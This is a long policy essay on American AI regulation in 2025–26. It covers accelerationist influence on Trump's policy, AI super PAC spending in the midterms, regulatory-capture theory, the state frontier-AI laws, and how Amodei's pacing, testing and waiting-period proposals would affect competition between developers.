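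The federal pressure may have had some effect in Colorado. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. But Colorado's governor had doubted the original law since he signed it, and legislators had already delayed it once, so the lawsuits weren't the only cause.

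By late 2026, the plan for a single national standard was moving away from what its supporters wanted. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding new duties for AI developers in three areas, including audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would leave stricter state laws in place and override only weaker ones.

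### Who persuaded Trump in 2026

A dispute inside the White House in 2026 gives the best evidence of who influenced federal policy. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times, describes how officials spent months preparing an order on government review of powerful models. They were alarmed by what Anthropic's Mythos could do to computer networks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared attacks on banks. In May, Trump called off the signing hours before it was due. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, told others that Sacks had talked him out of it in a last-minute call.

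Bessent and Wiles then got Trump to sign a smaller version of the order on 2 June. The rejected draft let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it. The signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), though some people in the industry had wanted 14. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump says "we refuse to stifle this innovation", makes the whole scheme voluntary, and states that the section on it must not be read as authorising compulsory licences. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law, so the administration quickly set aside its dislike of licensing when officials were alarmed.

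Demis Hassabis of Google made the next proposal, a body funded by AI companies that would set standards as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does for American stockbrokers. Many executives liked the idea. Trump dropped it after Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk each told him that they didn't, partly because the body might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Their objection is sound on accelerationist grounds, and it also fits their financial interests, since they are the owners of rival companies and a chipmaker that earns more when its customers build more.

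Trump's reasons seem simpler than the accelerationists' theories. In September, after Amodei and others had called for pacing, he wrote that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). His other stated concerns were the economy and China, which he summed up as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also objected to a pause because he thought China would overtake the United States. Neither man needed Verdon or Andreessen to reach that view. But the accelerationists had access to Trump. Sacks could telephone him, and Huang had him on speakerphone at a live recording of All-In on the day of the "HOAX" post.

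### Free markets, with exceptions

Andreessen's *Manifesto* favours leaving technology to the market, but the Trump administration has repeatedly intervened in it. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. It also put 50 per cent tariffs on steel and many copper products, which companies need to build data centres. The Action Plan limits federal purchases of language models to developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", so officials have to decide what counts as bias. Under the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the government also supports selected packages of American AI products abroad to secure "continued technological dominance", though Hayek would have doubted that officials could know which packages to select.

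Accelerationist aims conflict over chip exports. A free trader would let Nvidia sell to anyone, while someone who wants the United States to dominate AI would keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, some of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military firms. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted the sales. Members of both parties now want Congress to permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

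Supporters of free markets can accept some of this without contradiction. Adam Smith defended laws that reserved British trade for British ships because he thought defence mattered more than wealth. A ban on selling advanced chips to a military rival fits that exception, but charging a fee for permission to sell them does not, because the fee does not reduce the danger. Trump's conduct in November is even harder to reconcile with free-market principles. He and Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to bring back Huang, who had resigned over a security scandal. The directors had said they would not, but they reinstated him within days.

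### Leading the Future

Wealthy accelerationists also tried to influence who sits in Congress. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, supports light national rules that override stricter state ones. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from Molly White's tracker of political money, shows that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each and that Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. These four people supplied more than 90% of the money the tracker counts. An affiliated group, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors.

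The Leading the Future network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as raising a huge sum, using it to punish a few opponents, and giving money to friendly candidates in both parties. The network therefore has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Public First's donors include Amodei, and Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated non-profit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

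In March 2026, the three Republicans that Leading the Future backed in House primaries in Texas and North Carolina all won, as Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports. The network then tried to make an example of Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, by spending more than $8 million against him in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. According to Citation Needed's figures, nearly all the money the network spent opposing candidates in the whole election was spent against Bores.

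He lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The campaign also hurt the network's fundraising. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later said he would give no more. A campaign like this may still frighten other legislators into dropping bills or not introducing them, and nobody can count the bills that are never introduced.

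By the autumn voters had turned against the industry, mostly over data centres and jobs. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future made one large exception, spending $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. On the same day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

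NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that at least 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, against 10 of 17 for Public First. The first figure is weak evidence of the network's power, because so many of its candidates had safe seats. The South Carolina result doesn't prove that AI money hurts the candidates it supports either, since Democrats won nearly everywhere and took both houses of Congress. The positions taken by the network's own candidates are better evidence of its influence. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another major beneficiary, called for federal guardrails.

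Money may still help to block laws, which is easier than passing them. A Senate bill usually needs 60 votes, and the Democrats will have 56. Overriding Trump's veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, where the Democrats hold about 259 seats. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, pointed out the 60-vote requirement after the election.

### Bannon and Sanders

The opposition now comes from both the left and the right. In September 2026, Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, organised by the Future of Life Institute. The other speakers included Blackburn, who had led the revolt against the moratorium; the conservative congressman Chip Roy; and Randi Weingarten, head of a teachers' union.

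Sanders and Bannon agreed on the danger but not on what to do about it. Sanders, who already wanted a pause and a treaty, announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI. Bannon told the audience that "we're not doomers" and wanted Trump to act without waiting for Congress. He also wanted all Chinese nationals removed from American laboratories. An alliance with such different aims can block a bill, as the moratorium's opponents did in 2025, more easily than it can write one.

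Accelerationists would agree with Bannon's main complaint. Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* quotes him accusing the AI companies of exploiting a crisis by "creating a moat, a cartel". Sacks had made a similar accusation days earlier, and Vance said that companies begging for regulation looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". All three distrust the big laboratories' motives, but Sacks concludes that the government should leave the companies to existing law, while Bannon wants the government to control them. Accelerationists have done a lot to encourage this distrust, but people who share it can still disagree about whether to regulate the laboratories.

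### Europe and China

Sacks argues that product liability should discipline AI companies, without a system of government approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe is about to apply this idea more strictly than the United States. From 9 December 2026, new European Union rules treat software as a product, so people injured by a defective program can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. But the EU also regulates AI in advance through its 2024 AI Act, and the argument about growth has gained ground in that area. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying some of the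 Act's main duties.

China's AI industry counts against the view that speed requires a free market. In 2025 the Chinese government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent of users by 2027, and it directs money and officials towards that goal. It also requires companies to pass a security assessment and register their chatbots before offering them to the public. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders despite this licensing system and a shortage of advanced chips. The assessments deal largely with political content, so they may slow research less than strict safety tests would. Still, China's progress under an approval system weakens the claim that any such system would make the United States lose the AI race to China.

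### A veneer?

White charges that e/acc puts a philosophical veneer on what the industry already wanted, and American policy since 2024 offers plenty of evidence for this. Government ethics rules made Sacks's venture firm sell only some of its AI holdings, and some officials were suspicious enough to look into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. Executives' positions on Hassabis's proposed regulator matched their companies' interests fairly well. Leading the Future gave freely to politicians with no particular record on AI, which is a better way to buy access than to spread a philosophy.

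The clearest sign that people sincerely hold accelerationist beliefs would be that they act on them against their own interests. A few people in the industry have acted against their apparent interests, as Musk did when he supported SB 1047, but his support went against the accelerationist position. Verdon's beliefs are harder to explain by business interests, because he began arguing for them anonymously, when they could do little for his career. However, he now sells chips to the industry he wants to speed up.

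Accelerationists' financial interests don't show that their arguments are wrong. A drug company that says price controls would reduce research has an obvious motive, but it may also be right. Likewise, Hayek's argument about local knowledge is no stronger or weaker because Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, repeats it. Safety advocates can have financial interests too, since Anthropic might gain from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

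Motives matter more when the public has to take a claim on trust. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate puts a dollar figure on Andreessen's growth premise, but it depends on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. Legislators should give it little weight until someone without a stake has done the calculation.

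Money also affects which accelerationist ideas become policy. Accelerationists have argued for fewer rules, for open models and against concentrated power. Deregulation had rich sponsors and became federal policy within days of Trump's return to office. The government endorsed open models but did little else to support them. It acted against the third aim by buying a stake in one chipmaker and lobbying the board of another.

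## Do AI safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors?

Accelerationists also accuse their opponents of self-interest, saying that safety rules would protect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from rivals too small to comply. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it has happened in enough other industries that the accusation needs a detailed answer.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries usually seek regulation themselves and get most of the benefit from it. If a rule takes $1 a year from each of 100 million customers and splits it equally among four companies, each company gains $25 million a year, so the companies lobby for the rule, while each customer loses too little to lobby against it.

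Stigler thought an industry could want four things from the state: subsidies, control over who enters the market, help against substitutes, and fixed prices. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since it was created in 1938. Congress began dismantling the board's controls in 1978 despite objections from most big airlines, so a captured regulator can lose its power.

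In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules win public support. Baptists in the American South campaigned to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they had no legal competition for one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the two groups did not need to coordinate.

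In June 2023, Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" applied Yandle's idea to AI. In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open source. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the largest banks had after the 2008 financial crisis. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models, which would give it the control over entry that Stigler described.

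### What other rules did to small firms

The best-known recent evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. In "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" (2022), Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones. Few apps find many users, but nobody knows in advance which ones will, so the missing apps probably included some successes. They estimated that in the long run the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, not counting the value of the extra privacy.

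In "Privacy and Market Concentration", Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how the same law affected more than 27,000 websites' use of outside companies for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, sites were using 15 per cent fewer of these companies for European visitors. They tended to keep Google and Facebook and drop smaller companies, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent. By the end of 2018, both changes had faded except among advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely.

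Andreessen's bank example is weaker than it looks. Americans founded more than 100 banks a year between 1990 and 2008, but only seven in total from 2009 to 2013. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2016 that at least three-quarters of this fall would have happened without any new regulation, because interest rates were very low and demand for banking was weak. The Fed regulates banks, so they had some reason to prefer that answer, but low rates do reduce a new bank's profits.

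Rules can burden medium-sized firms more than small ones. In "The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States" (2022), Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang used data on people's occupations to estimate the share of each workplace's wage bill spent on complying with rules. The share was highest in workplaces with about 500 employees. Very small firms often escape rules, and very large ones spread the cost over more staff. If AI rules work in the same way, they will weigh most on medium-sized challengers, whereas Andreessen and Sacks talk mainly about start-ups.

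The GDPR applied to almost everyone who handled Europeans' personal data, from Google to a student with one app. Legislators can avoid much of that damage by exempting small developers, as the American states have done.

### The state laws

None of the three American state laws on frontier AI requires a developer to ask permission before building or releasing a model. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing a broader bill, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators split developers this way to aim the law at the largest companies.

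These large developers must publish a framework showing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and publish a report on each new model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), this report includes the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

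New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, which will take place every year from 2028.

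By a rough calculation, complying with these laws costs the companies they cover little. If a developer needed 20 people, at $500,000 each, to write the frameworks, report incidents and deal with auditors, it would spend $10 million. That is 2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.05 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. It would be half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million, but the laws don't require a company that small to do most of this work.

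The laws may not burden the leading companies much because they change little. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually defends free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

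The revenue threshold even favours some well-funded newcomers. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Such a company could train a model as powerful as Anthropic's and still have only the lighter duties. This leaves a gap in the law's protection of the public, but it makes it easier for new companies to enter the market.

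Large developers could still capture the rules later, when officials fill in the details. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Large developers can afford to send people to every meeting about those choices.

### Where the frontier starts

The threshold became a serious dispute in October 2026, when a draft federal bill written by Anthropic reached Congress. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that the draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

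Computing costs give some idea of which companies each threshold would cover. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice. At a rent of $2 an hour, 10²⁵ calculations cost about $14 million, 10²⁶ about $140 million and 10²⁷ about $1.4 billion. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at around 10²⁷. Compliance work costing $10 million would therefore add about 0.7 per cent to the cost of training a leading model, but about 70 per cent to the cost of training one just over Anthropic's threshold.

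Sacks is right about this threshold. Many start-ups can raise $14 million, and as chips get cheaper, more of them will cross a fixed threshold every year. But Congress could solve this without abandoning the rest of the bill. It could copy the states' revenue test, or set the threshold at a share of the computing used for the largest recent models, so that it rises with them.

A second complaint is about companies that adapt existing models. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks said Amodei's plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use. California's SB 53 already avoids most of this problem, because a company that adapts somebody else's model becomes a frontier developer only if its own work uses more than 10²⁶ calculations. A federal law without such a clause could burden thousands of ordinary businesses.

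### The pacing dispute

In July 2026, employees of the American frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, counted more than 1,300 signatures. The letter proposes no rule, so it can't protect any company by itself.

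One way of carrying it out would need close watching, however. Zvi quotes policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who suggested that the companies form a consortium to enforce coordinated delays, with a narrow antitrust exemption. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly are normally breaking the law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. An AI consortium would have a much better reason to go slowly, but its members would also save a great deal of money by not trying to outspend each other.

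Amodei first called for pacing on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies coordinate their standards and pace, and that governments seek a wider agreement with China. He conceded that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support. His rivals quickly supported him but committed to different things. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes Altman promising to admit independent evaluators too, while Hassabis approved the direction and said the details needed work. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

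By 30 November, Amodei wanted a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and safety requirements that rise with a model's capability. Hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" and argued that it consisted of fixed costs that big laboratories could absorb. Huang had similarly claimed in June 2025 that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only his own company should build it. Amodei denied ever saying so. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that the plan, despite its many controls on AI, had none on the officials who could shut it down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) takes its title from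 his verdict.

Andreessen Horowitz would leave developers free to train what they like and regulate harmful uses of AI instead. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), two of its staff, argue that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. But a rule about uses does not naturally exempt small companies. A start-up that sells software for choosing job applicants would be subject to such a rule from its first customer, whereas SB 53 does not apply to it. The approach protects small firms only if the states mostly enforce existing laws, such as those against fraud and discrimination, and write few new ones.

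Fist and Khan are more open to pacing than the investors are. They would first work out which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, then encourage companies to move staff and computing power from those into safety work and practical uses. They also think doing nothing risks a monopoly. Companies already use their best models internally for weeks or months before selling them, and if AI research speeds up, a single company could get far ahead of the public in that time, as Verdon fears.

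### Testing, blocking and waiting

Three of Amodei's proposals would affect competition directly, and they would not treat all developers alike:

| Proposal | Leading developer | Close rival | Start-up behind the frontier | Developer of the strongest open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testing | Pays easily, but could wait in a queue | Pays the same from a smaller income | Pays nothing if the threshold is high | Has to pass even with safeguards removed |
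| Power to block training | Reaches the limit first | Can catch up while the leader waits | Feels little direct effect | Can't meet a rule to keep weights secret |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Loses some of its lead | Waits too, or not at all, depending on the wording | Can still build products on new models | Has to delay publication |

Testing comes closest to fitting Sacks's complaint. When Hassabis proposed an industry body in the summer, Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). A queue is quite likely if the testing agency is small. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If each test took 30 days, one team testing them one at a time would need four months. The delay would hurt Google more than a company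 that releases one model a year, unless officials let favoured companies go first.

The choice of evaluators matters as much as the length of testing. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, argues that the likely evaluators have financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so the company would in effect set the standards for its rivals. Much of the article's argument rests on assumptions rather than evidence, but licensed inspectors have caused problems before. In 1975 American securities regulators began relying on credit ratings from a few recognised agencies. Three of these agencies still issue about 95 per cent of ratings, and before 2008 they gave top marks to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. The companies selling the securities had chosen and paid the agencies. For AI, the government could charge developers a fee and assign the evaluators itself.

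The power to block training could help or hurt the leader, depending on where the thresholds are set. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's essay gives no figures for them and would leave them to an agency. If no company has reached a threshold yet, the leader reaches it first and has to stop until its safeguards are good enough. A rival three months behind would reach it while the leader was still working on those safeguards. If the leader has already passed the threshold and the law exempts existing models, only the followers have to stop. The 1938 airline law similarly gave existing carriers their routes automatically.

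An agency with this power could also misuse it. But the government already cut off Fable 5 in June with a letter that gave no details of its concerns. Amodei's proposed law would require officials to follow a defined procedure, which might give developers more protection than they had then.

Open-weight developers have the best reason to fear the blocking power. A developer can't publish a model and also protect its weights from thieves, so any safety standard that requires such protection amounts to a ban on open models above the threshold. The ban would remove a cheap substitute for the leaders' products, which is one of the favours Stigler expected industries to seek. Hot Air reports that Chinese open models cost up to 30 times less than American ones. The restriction also has a serious safety rationale, since nobody can withdraw a published model. Sincere and self-interested people therefore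 want the same rule, almost exactly as Yandle described. Congress could limit the damage by requiring secrecy only for models that fail a test for a specific danger, such as biological weapons.

The waiting period would probably reduce the leader's advantage. While it waited, a company could use its new model for safety work but not to build the next model. If the wait meant that capability doubled every three months instead of every month, a company with a three-month lead would be twice as capable as its rival instead of eight times as capable.

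The wording could make the wait much harsher for the leader. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version, which covers only models that raise the state of the art, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If Congress copied this rule with a 90-day wait, a leader that finished its model on 1 January could use it for research from 1 April. A rival that finished an equally good model on 1 March would not be raising the state of the art, so it could start at once, a month before the leader. In The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Amodei says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so the rule could erase a typical lead in a single generation.

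Chinese developers would not have to wait. Amodei estimates that they are six to twelve months behind, so two 90-day waits could use up a six-month American lead, though Chinese developers also learn from American models and would slow down somewhat if American developers did. They show no sign of giving up AI development. Hot Air reports that two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a plan for AI that improves its own successors. The Chinese government's safety framework warns about such AI.

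Chinese officials and state media still read Amodei's call as an attack. A foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state newspaper Global Times accused him of trying to hold China back with "regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation fits the export controls Amodei also wants, which would deny Chinese companies chips and access to data centres abroad, but not the speed limit, which would give them time to catch up. The export controls would also protect Anthropic from its cheapest competitors, whatever his reasons for supporting them.

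### Reading the proposer's motives

Amodei's critics doubt his sincerity. His September essay appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and he wants the law to require much of what his company already does. When Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January, one critic quoted by Hot Air suggested that the company had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint.

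In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and that a developer that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company seeking protection from competitors would instead ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield companies that follow the rules from lawsuits. Amodei also says that he never meant to burden small companies. The 10²⁵ threshold in his company's draft is hard to reconcile with that, whether it was chosen out of ambition or copied from an old definition in European law.

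Safety advocates disliked the draft too. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some were "viscerally angry" because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it. Others want to keep the companies out of the drafting altogether. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues from the left that Trump is a fool to reject regulation, but that nobody should leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who has a bill with Sanders to ban superintelligence, answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better".

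Rivals' reactions are better evidence of a rule's likely effects than anyone's stated motives. Musk supported pacing even though xAI was behind the leaders, which suggests that pacing doesn't mainly protect them. Slower progress at the frontier would give xAI time to catch up. Earlier he had opposed Hassabis's proposed standards body, which might have given the leaders power over his company. Zuckerberg, who was also behind, doubted both pacing and the standards body. Rao, who has no frontier company to protect, supports pacing because he expects it to bring more progress in the end.
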